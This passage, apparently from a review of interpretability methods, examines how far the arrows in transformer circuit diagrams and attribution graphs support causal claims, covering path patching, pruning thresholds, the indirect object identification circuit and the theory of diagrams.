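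Whether an effect is direct also depends on which components the diagram contains. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty*, a 2015 paper on software for causal diagrams, explains that an arrow represents only the part of an effect that no other variable in the diagram mediates. Suppose a head affects a later head through an MLP layer. In a diagram that contains only heads, a direct arrow between the two heads represents this effect. If we add the MLP layer to the diagram, the same effect becomes indirect.

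### Path patching step by step

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change it for only one receiver. In the "Mary" task, for example, they wanted to know which earlier heads affect the query of a head that copies the correct name. The procedure for one earlier head is:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with the names replaced by three random ones. Save the activations from both runs.
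2. Run the original prompt again, but give the earlier head its output from the second prompt. Hold all the other heads at their saved outputs from the original prompt, and let the MLP layers and normalization recompute.
3. Save the query that the name-copying head would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a final time, replacing only that query with the saved one. Let everything after it respond as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference between the two names.

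Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Four earlier heads clearly lowered the model's preference for the correct name, and these became the circuit's inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure, with the final residual stream as the receiver, to find the heads that affect the logits directly.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks routes through them but not routes through MLP layers, so a "direct" path in this paper can pass through several MLP layers. The paper also measures the final effect on the logits rather than on the receiver, so a large change in a query could produce a small measured effect if later heads compensate.

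Patching determined which heads belong in the published circuit graph. The graph's arrows show only the positions that heads read from and write to, so a reader can't tell from them how large the patching effects were.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, this gives

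output = f_2(f_1(p) + q) + f_1(r) + s

where p, q, r and s are normally the same input. To patch one route, we change one copy.

Apply this to the earlier example, in which the first layer adds a copy of its input and the second adds the square of its input. With all four copies equal to 1, the output is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Setting r to 0 removes the first layer's direct route to the output and lowers the output by 1. Setting p to 0 removes its route through the second layer and lowers the output by 3. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 4, which is the first layer's total effect.

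The effects add up here because the two routes meet only in the final sum. But the routes of p and q meet inside the square, so setting either p or q to 0 lowers the output by 3, while setting both to 0 lowers it by 4, not 6. Numbers printed on separate arrows therefore can't always be added, even when each is correct.

### How attribution graphs are built

Path patching requires new runs of the model for each path, and its results depend on the replacement values. Ameisen and colleagues wanted the arrows' contributions to add up to the value being explained, so they replaced or fixed the nonlinear parts of the network between the nodes.

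They first trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of learned features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features, hoping that each feature would represent something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital". The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

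With this substitute in place, the research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. Agreement on half the prompts would still be too low for the substitute to serve as a guide to individual answers.

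The second step therefore adapts the substitute to a single prompt. The researchers record the attention weights and normalization divisors from the original run and hold them fixed. They also add an error term at every layer and position to correct for whatever the features don't reproduce. The adapted model then has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

Between one feature and the next, only linear operations remain. The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

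A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w_{s→t} adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, without passing through another feature. Other arrows start at token embeddings and error terms, and some end at logits.

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0.5), and the target reads with the weights (1, 2). The route along the residual stream has a weight of 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2. If a head also puts half its attention on the same position and copies the vector unchanged, it adds a second route with a weight of 0.5·2 = 1. The total weight w is then 2 + 1 = 3, and the arrow has a value of 2·3 = 6.

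If an arrow adds 6 to a target feature's input and the other arrows add up to −4, the total input is 2. That is above the target's threshold of 1, so its activation is 2. Removing the source would lower the input to −4 and switch the target off, so its activation would fall by 2, not 6. The arrow shows exactly how much the source adds to the target's input, but not how much the target's activation would change if we removed the source.

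One arrow can also combine many routes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a 2025 paper, measured how many attention heads contribute to each arrow in such graphs, comparing GPT-2 with a version trained further to use far fewer attention connections. An arrow looks the same in both models' graphs, but the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions, to account for 90% of an arrow's score.

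Fixing the attention weights has a larger drawback, because the graph can't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt in which "Aunt Sally" occurs early and the text later stops after "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". But it has no arrow for the role of the first "Aunt", which an induction head would use to find where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

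Anyone who tests these arrows needs to decide whether attention stays fixed during the test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, another 2025 paper, used graphs with fixed attention but tested them by swapping features while attention could change. It suggests that this mismatch plausibly explains why some of the swaps failed.

### Large weights that the network never uses

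The same features show that a large weight between two features doesn't mean one contributes to the other. If the two are never active together, the weight between them carries no contribution. Ameisen and colleagues compared the weights of 1,000 features with their activity on about 150 million tokens. Even many of the very largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. The researchers call such connections interference and think they arise because millions of features share the residual stream. The sample may have missed rare texts on which some of these connections matter.

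One remedy is to multiply each weight by the source's average activation on tokens where the target is active. Connections that the network never uses then get a value of zero. For one feature that promotes the names of games, a version of this method made many more of the top connections interpretable. But the method also discards some inhibitory connections that matter. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the connection between them gets a value of zero.

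### Arrows calculated from gradients

Many recent graphs use gradients to calculate their arrows, and small differences in the calculation change what the arrows mean. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a January 2026 paper, uses the original MLP neurons as nodes. If the gradient can pass through the MLP layers between two neurons, an arrow represents the source neuron's total effect on the target. If the calculation blocks the gradient through those layers, the arrow represents the direct effect. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically describes attribution graphs, blocks it. Two graphs with the same neurons could therefore have very different arrows because of this one setting.

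A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, so it can miss the effect of a large one. For the neuron B above, the estimated effect of raising a from 1 to 2 is the gradient times the change, or 0 × 1 = 0, but the real effect is 1. Methods that use this estimate are popular because they need only two ordinary runs and one backward pass instead of a run for every replacement. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes one of them, edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to single connections.

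Elhage and colleagues point out the same problem in attention. Suppose a head's scores for two positions are 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995. Multiplying the first score by the gradient of that weight gives about 0.0005, which suggests that the score hardly matters, but setting the score to 0 would lower the weight to 0.5. When an induction head attends almost entirely to one position, the token that directed its attention there could therefore look unimportant.

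*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, also from January 2026, multiplies the gradient by the source's activation and describes the result as "the causal influence" of one feature on another. That wording treats a contribution as an effect. If B = a², for instance, then at a = 1 the gradient times a is 2, but setting a to zero lowers B by only 1. The two are equal when B is linear in a over the whole range of the change.

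### What can we infer from a missing arrow?

In the causal graphs that Pearl developed, a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow. According to Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, an arrow indicates only that one variable may influence another, whereas a missing arrow claims "zero influence". In the diagram

smoking → tar in the lungs → lung cancer

there is no arrow from smoking straight to cancer, so the diagram claims that smoking causes cancer only through tar. If we added that arrow, the diagram would claim less. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) likewise places a causal diagram's assumptions in its missing arrows.

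Not every causal graph follows this rule. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, a 2026 paper on predicting cardiovascular disease, a missing arrow means that the literature contains no evidence for an effect. The paper explains this in its text, but a reader who saw only the graph would probably misread it.

Architecture diagrams come closest to following Pearl's rule. An arrow between two boxes means that data can pass from one to the other, though the weights may make the influence zero. If the architecture provides no route, there is no influence. In a decoder-only model, for example, the mask stops any information in a later token from reaching an earlier position.

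In circuit and attribution graphs, a missing arrow usually means only that the influence fell below a threshold or that the researchers didn't draw it. Ameisen and colleagues remove most arrows before examining the graph. Their algorithm takes the absolute values of the contributions to each node and rescales them to sum to 1, so 6, −3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It multiplies these shares along every path to the output to give each node an influence score. It then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence and the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

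This typically leaves about one arrow in 500. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same thresholds to a transformer that generates images. Its graphs for features in the part of the network that processes the image began with an average of 1.8 million arrows. Merging positions reduced this to about 274,000, and pruning reduced it further to about 20,700. The removed arrows can matter together even if each one is negligible, because the thresholds allow pruning to remove about a fifth of the influence.

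An arrow can also be missing because the diagram omits one of the nodes it would connect. Attribution graphs normally contain only active features, so neuron B in our example would not appear, nor would the arrow to it from C. Yet C keeps B at 0, and setting c to 0 would raise B to 2. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the default graph leaves them out.

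Sometimes people remove arrows for clarity. The simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* group similar features into boxes and leave out parts that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem.

Path patching can test whether the paths a graph leaves out matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat a circuit as the claim that all paths outside it are unimportant. They give those paths a different input, keep the original input on the circuit's paths, and measure how much the model's loss changes. They tested the simplest account of induction in a small attention-only network, on a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% is a perfect match. That account scored 28%. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised the score to 49%, so some of the missing arrows mattered.

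### A corrected composition diagram

An arrow can also be missing because of a programming error, as happened in the composition diagram by Elhage and colleagues. The diagram shows how strongly each first-layer head connects to the queries, keys and values of each second-layer head. For keys, the score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The bars have the same meaning as in the earlier composition score, and the quantity they stand for is called the Frobenius norm. For queries, the transpose of W_QK takes its place, and for values, the later head's own W_OV does. The researchers subtracted the score expected for random matrices, so a missing connection meant no more overlap than chance, not zero overlap.

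In the original figure, the only significant connections ran from one first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, to the keys of some second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads.

After publication, the researchers found a bug in their software for multiplying matrices. The full product for keys is W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, a very large matrix that depends on only a few directions. To save time, the software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, giving, for example, W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ, which is much smaller. This shortcut is valid for some quantities, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is the same for AB and BA.

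It isn't valid for the Frobenius norm. Let A have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let B have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then AB has a single nonzero entry, 1, so its norm is 1. But BA contains only zeros, so its norm is 0. Both traces are 0.

In the reordered product, the earlier head's W_V is next to the later head's W_Q, so the score is high when the information that the earlier head moves into the later head's keys is also the kind that the later head uses for its queries. An induction head needs this match to find the token it copies, so the unintended score picked out the induction mechanism very clearly and filtered out other connections.

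In the corrected figure, the connection from the previous-token head is as important as before, but there are others. The main one is from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which two of the induction heads also rely on. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the network has more composition between heads than they had first thought. The bug affected only this diagram, and the basic account of induction still holds. But readers could reasonably have concluded from the original figure that the induction heads depended on a single earlier head.

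## Do the arrows in published circuits hold up as causal claims?

Some arrows hold up in a limited sense. Researchers have changed what one component sends to another on a particular kind of prompt, and found that the output changes as the arrow implies. There is much less evidence that the arrows in a published circuit are the only important ones, or that a second search would find the same set. Researchers usually score a circuit with every connection between its chosen components left in place, so a good score doesn't show that the arrows are right.

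### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example is the graph for the "Mary" task. Researchers call it the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, because Mary is the indirect object in "John gave a drink to Mary". A person could do the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads of GPT-2 small do something similar.

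The figure places each step at a token. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads at the same position attend to the token after the first "John", which they find using previous-token heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads both signal that the name is a repeat. At the final position, inhibition heads pass this signal to the queries of the name-copying heads, which then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The two remaining groups are the backup heads and a pair of negative heads. The negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

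Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, using path patching to find what each group depends on:

| Connection | Result of patching it |
|---|---|
| Name-copying and negative heads → logits | Three heads lowered the preference for "Mary" and two raised it |
| Inhibition heads → queries of the name-copying heads | Four heads lowered the preference, and the name-copying heads attended more to the first "John" |
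| Duplicate-token and induction heads → values of the inhibition heads | Four heads lowered the preference |
| Previous-token heads → keys of the induction heads | Two heads had a significant effect |

They also tested whether the signal in the third row contains the repeated name itself or the place where the name first occurred. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different position signal lowered the preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. This is good evidence for the arrow, because the experiment could easily have come out the other way.

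Other arrows have less support, though they look the same in the figure as the well-tested ones. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues didn't use the weights to check whether the induction heads read what the previous-token heads write, and they didn't investigate how an induction head's output comes to represent a position.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. Let F be the average difference between the two names' logits, M the full model and C the circuit.

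A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The full model scored 3.56 on the prompts and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two identical routes to an answer and either is enough. A circuit with only the first route would be perfectly faithful. The omission shows up if we remove the first route from both, because the model still works and the circuit has nothing left. Completeness therefore requires that

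|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

stays small for every set K of the circuit's components, where "\ K" means with K removed. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Wang and colleagues could not explain most of these sets, which mixed heads from several groups.

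Minimality requires every component to matter in at least some situation. For each head v, there should be a set K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference to the circuit:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

All the heads passed, but for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's score.

The 87% alone is no reason to prefer the published circuit, because a simpler circuit was at least as faithful. The simpler circuit had no backup or negative heads and fewer heads of some other kinds, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, but the two circuits did about equally badly in the worst-case search.

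### What the scores leave untested

Because F is an average over prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, its faithfulness gap would be zero. *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) makes this kind of criticism, showing that an overall score can hide failures on individual inputs. It also shows that scores are sensitive to the ablation method.

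In the same year, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues) proposed formal tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality. These tests replace a judgement such as "87% looks high" with a stated hypothesis and a rule for rejecting it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

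The most serious problem for someone interpreting the arrows is that most studies remove components, not connections. Suppose a head has arrows to 100 later components and the circuit includes only one of those arrows. The usual test keeps the head and all 100 arrows. A stricter test keeps the one arrow and replaces what the head sends along the other 99. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit's apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the usual test than on the stricter one.

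Wang and colleagues also computed their three scores by removing heads at particular token positions. The 87% is therefore evidence that the 26 heads together can do most of the task while the MLP layers keep running. Their evidence for the individual arrows comes from path patching.

### How a threshold decides which arrows appear

Automated searches do work on arrows. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, called ACDC, starts with every connection and tries removing them one at a time. To remove a connection, it replaces what one component sends to the other with the value from an altered prompt. It deletes the connection for good if

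KL(full model's prediction ‖ prediction without the connection) < τ

where KL measures how far the predicted probabilities moved and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. An arrow in the result means that removing it at that point in the search changed the prediction by at least τ.

No value of τ is correct in itself, because raising it makes the graph smaller but a poorer match to the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values, each about 2.5 times the next. For Pythia-1.4B, they chose one that kept 2.6% of about 80,600 possible connections, or about 2,100 arrows. In their models, moving one step up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three, so choosing a neighboring value could have produced a figure with about 1,000 or 5,000 arrows.

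The thresholds in attribution graphs have a similar effect. In *DifFRACT*, the graphs for text features started out smaller than those for image features but were larger after pruning. Influence was more evenly spread among the text features, so the algorithm kept more of them to reach 80% of the total, and so a denser graph may not mean a more complicated mechanism.

The order of removal also affects which arrows remain. In the network with two routes, either route is enough to produce the prediction. If the algorithm starts by removing the first route, the prediction doesn't change, so it leaves that route out and keeps the second, which is now essential. If it starts with the second route, it keeps the first. Both graphs reproduce the network's prediction, but each lacks an arrow that the network uses.

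### Can several circuits fit the same behaviour?

The arrows in published circuits can hold up as causal claims, at least in small networks. In a 2025 study described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as AND and OR, then listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They found several error-free circuits for the same network, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's causal structure. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

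Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained language models. They gave each model a sequence of random words, made up of five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed set. Running ACDC three times for each of these five word sets in each of five models gave 75 circuits.

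The models seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits found for rare words had different arrows, and more of them. Arrows found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the arrows shared by most frequency bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also suggested that they were interchangeable. Repeated runs within one band also produced different arrows.

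The tests could detect differences in accuracy larger than about 1 to 3 percentage points, but could have missed smaller ones. The researchers trained six small transformers on a task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that they could distinguish the two circuits with their method.

For IOI, the circuit itself may also vary between prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small and two other models and found that the circuits fell into families by sentence template. The same name-copying head could do the same job in different families while receiving different internal signals, and a single IOI figure averages over these differences.

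Two circuit graphs with different arrows are therefore not enough to show that there are two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the arrows that appear in most runs. That removes accidental arrows, but in the two-route network it could also remove both routes if each appeared in only half the runs.

### Consistency and specificity

Researchers may learn little about a task even from a repeatable circuit. In a study that first appeared in May 2026, Li and Subramani measured two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if it differs meaningfully from the circuits for other tasks.

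They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked a model's parts by estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The parts kept for at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

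They estimated effects with two methods. The first, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at five points between the original and the altered prompt, to capture the effects of large changes that a single gradient can miss. For neuron B in the earlier example, the plain gradient missed the effect of raising a from 1 to 2, but EAP-IG gives 1.2, close to the true effect of 1. The second method, RelP, uses modified rules for calculating gradients.

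The study reports three quantities:

- Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set with the same number and types of parts, as a share of the model's original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit minus the average lost by removing the other five tasks' circuits, in percentage points.

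| Parts | Method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

The consistency of whole-component circuits depends on how many prompts a component must appear for. When the requirement was every prompt rather than half of them, mean reuse under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%.

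Part of the lack of specificity comes from the size of the boxes. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is 24. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these were MLP layers, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 drawn from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logic and IOI could even be identical. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also between −0.6 and 2.7 points in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contained many more heads.

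Addition was an exception. Removing the components that its circuit didn't share with another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

A circuit shared across prompts can miss the part of a task that determines the answer, as happens in indirect object identification (IOI). Removing the shared neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test with learned features in Gemma 2 2B, and removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts again did not reduce accuracy. But removing the top features for each prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

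The choice of method had a large effect on the circuits. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A reader comparing circuits from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks. The choice of ablation mattered less here, since replacing whole components with averages instead of zeros gave specificity gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

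These results concern small models and short answers. They also concern the boxes in a circuit diagram rather than the arrows, because Li and Subramani defined a circuit by its components and included every connection between them. Two tasks could use the same components but connect them differently, and Li and Subramani wouldn't have detected the difference.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that a circuit of arrows can be specific to one task, in the sense that it can't perform another task alone, even if removing components the tasks share would damage both. The paper reports GPT-2 circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing sequences, found by directly ablating each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. The IOI circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.14 on sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.15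 on IOI. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequences.

### Do attribution graphs match the original model?

Attribution graphs need a separate check because their arrows describe a substitute for the model. The substitute gives the same output on the prompt but might compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph. They usually set a group of features to the negative of their normal values, kept the attention weights fixed, and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

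One graph shows how the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route to the answer starts from the words "plays" and "sport", and another starts from the name. Suppressing the features on either route strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the features on the other route, as we would expect if the routes are parallel.

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, but it ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. These results are better evidence for the separate routes than for any exact account of what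 happens along them. Ameisen and colleagues describe their results overall as generally consistent with the graphs in a qualitative sense, with some deviations.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives something closer to a share of confirmed arrows. It builds graphs for conversations, using features that represent a whole turn instead of a single token. It tested the 40 strongest arrows in each graph by adding a small vector in the source feature's direction and measuring the change in the target's input. The tests covered 300 conversations and three designs, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The change had the predicted sign for almost 100% of arrows on average, and for at least 38 of the 40 (95%) in every graph.

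This result strongly supports a narrow claim. Strong arrows are the most likely to have the right sign, and the thousands of weaker arrows in such graphs may have the right sign less often. A small push also tests the linear approximation where it should work best. It doesn't show what would happen if we removed the source altogether, or whether the target matters for the answer. Standard graphs also use features for single tokens, so we can't assume the 95% figure applies to them.

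A graph can also pass an internal check while describing the model badly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a model's weights but kept the features trained on the unedited model. Two scores measure how much of such a graph runs through features rather than through the error terms that make up for what the features miss. The replacement score counts only routes from prompt to answer that run entirely through features. The completeness score is calculated one step at a time, so routes that run partly through features receive partial credit. It is a different measure from Wang and colleagues' completeness.

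On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. The features no longer represented what the model was doing, and the error terms supplied what they missed. Because error terms have no incoming arrows, the graph can't show where the new answer comes from. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence that a graph's arrows match the model's mechanism.

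### What defenders of circuits can reply

Researchers usually intend a circuit to be something more modest than the unique, exact and general account that much of this criticism assumes. Wang and colleagues defined their task by 15 sentence templates and reported that their circuit failed the hardest tests. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the substitute model behind an attribution graph behaves like the original only on the given input. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, presents them as hypotheses for researchers to test with interventions.

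On this view, it is no objection that the IOI circuit can't complete sequences. Nor is it a problem in itself that two circuits fit the same behaviour, just as two routes on a map can both be correct. The reply is fair, but if a circuit is one of several adequate approximations, we can't use it to rule out other routes, and its performance on new inputs is an open question. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention earlier work in which the IOI circuit failed systematically even on some harmless inputs.

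A better defence is that circuits have predicted new results. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by selecting the one that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces both names and the part the model has to complete. The model ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase.

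This supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, but it doesn't support every arrow in the proposed mechanism. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. They found that the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis hadn't covered.

Agreement between methods is also some evidence that the arrows hold up. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied attribution graphs to the task of naming a later year, which researchers had already studied in GPT-2 with other methods. The replication recovered interesting structure with little human guidance, but there were also hints that learned features may divide up the computation differently. If so, two methods can both find a mechanism and still produce different arrows for it.

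### Which arrows can we read causally?

The evidence supports reading an arrow from A to B as a claim that, on prompts like those tested, replacing what A sends to B with a specified alternative changes B or the answer in a particular direction. For this reading, researchers must have tested that connection in the original model, not only in a substitute model or by removing A altogether, and we need to know what they held fixed. We can rely on the prediction more for new prompts if they also tested it on prompts they hadn't used to find the arrow.

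By this standard, the arrow from the inhibition heads to the name-copying heads is among the best supported in the field. Path patching changed both the name-copying heads' attention and the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues later adjusted a single direction between such heads to control which name the model avoided. Path patching also directly supports the arrow from the previous-token heads to the induction heads, but there have been fewer checks of how that arrow works in this task. A typical arrow in an attribution graph is a prediction about the original model until someone tests it, though a strong arrow probably has at least the right sign.

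Stronger causal claims about arrows need evidence that most published circuits lack. We can say that B depends on A only after showing that no other route takes over when the arrow is removed, which is doubtful even in the IOI circuit because of its backup heads. Showing that an arrow is specific to one task's mechanism would require comparing it with the arrows for other tasks. An arrow can also be missing only because the search kept an equivalent route instead.

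## Can a diagram avoid making unstated claims?

No diagram can completely avoid making unstated claims. Anyone who draws a network has to settle details that a sentence could leave open, and readers can see relations in the drawing that the author never considered. Stricter notation removes much of the doubt about tensor shapes and operations, and a good caption can explain what the arrows mean, but establishing what a trained component does takes experiments.

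### Free rides and over-specificity

Shimojima (2002), in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, explains both effects with a table of printers. Each row is a printer model and each column is a function. A circle means the model has the function, and a blank cell means it doesn't. Suppose we enter three facts: model A has only functions 1 and 3, model B has only 3 and 4, and model C has only 1, 3 and 6. The column for function 2 stays empty, so we see at once that none of the three models has it, although we didn't enter that fact. Shimojima calls this a free ride.

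The same table can't express "exactly two models have function 1" without adding information. We would have to put the circles in two particular rows, which specifies the two models, and we would have to decide every other cell too. This over-specificity and the free ride have the same source, since every cell in a table must either contain a circle or be blank. With six models and six functions, there are 2^36 (about 69 billion) possible tables, and each describes one complete state of affairs, so none can represent partial knowledge.

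Transformer diagrams offer free rides too. If we draw the MLP branch leaving the main line above the point where the attention branch rejoins it, we can correctly see that the MLP layer receives the attention layer's output. If both branches leave the line at the same point, as in a parallel block, we can see, also correctly, that the MLP layer doesn't receive that output.

Treating a blank as information can lead to a false conclusion in a circuit graph. Suppose researchers find that head A affects head B and that head B affects head C, and they draw A → B → C. Because there is no arrow directly from A to C, readers may conclude that A affects C only through B. Readers can safely interpret blanks in the printer table because a rule defines what they mean, but most circuit graphs have no such rule for missing arrows.

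The arrows a diagram does include can be too specific. Wang and colleagues' path patching, for example, showed that one head affects another either directly or through MLP layers. A sentence can leave both possibilities open, but an arrow has to go either straight to the second head or through an MLP box, and a straight arrow suggests a direct effect that the experiment did not establish.

Shimojima also describes derivative meaning, where a pattern has a meaning even though the diagram's rules define only its parts. For example, if one row of the printer table has more circles than another, the printer in that row has more functions. Readers of a circuit graph may likewise assume that the node with the most arrows is the most important. The rule for a single arrow doesn't support this, and a different pruning threshold could change the number of arrows.

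### Why people use pictures anyway

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if we can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever we can infer quickly from one we can also infer quickly from the other. A list of all the arrows in the "Mary" graph would be informationally equivalent to the graph's nodes and arrows. But to find what feeds into one head, we would have to search the whole list, whereas in the graph we can look at the arrows that end at that head.

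Larkin and Simon estimated how much a diagram reduces searching in a geometry proof. A typical rule needed about ten facts. If finding each fact means checking half of a 48-item list, finding all ten takes 240 checks. In a diagram the ten facts lie in one or two places, so by the same reasoning finding them takes 24 to 48 checks. The diagram also makes things like matching angles easy to recognize, but the proof takes four geometric inferences either way.

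Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, argue that pictures are easy to process partly because they are over-specific. A drawn triangle must be irregular, isosceles or equilateral, while the word "triangle" covers all three. Someone who reasons with the picture therefore has fewer possibilities to keep in mind. But if the task needs an abstraction that the picture can't express, the picture may get in the way.

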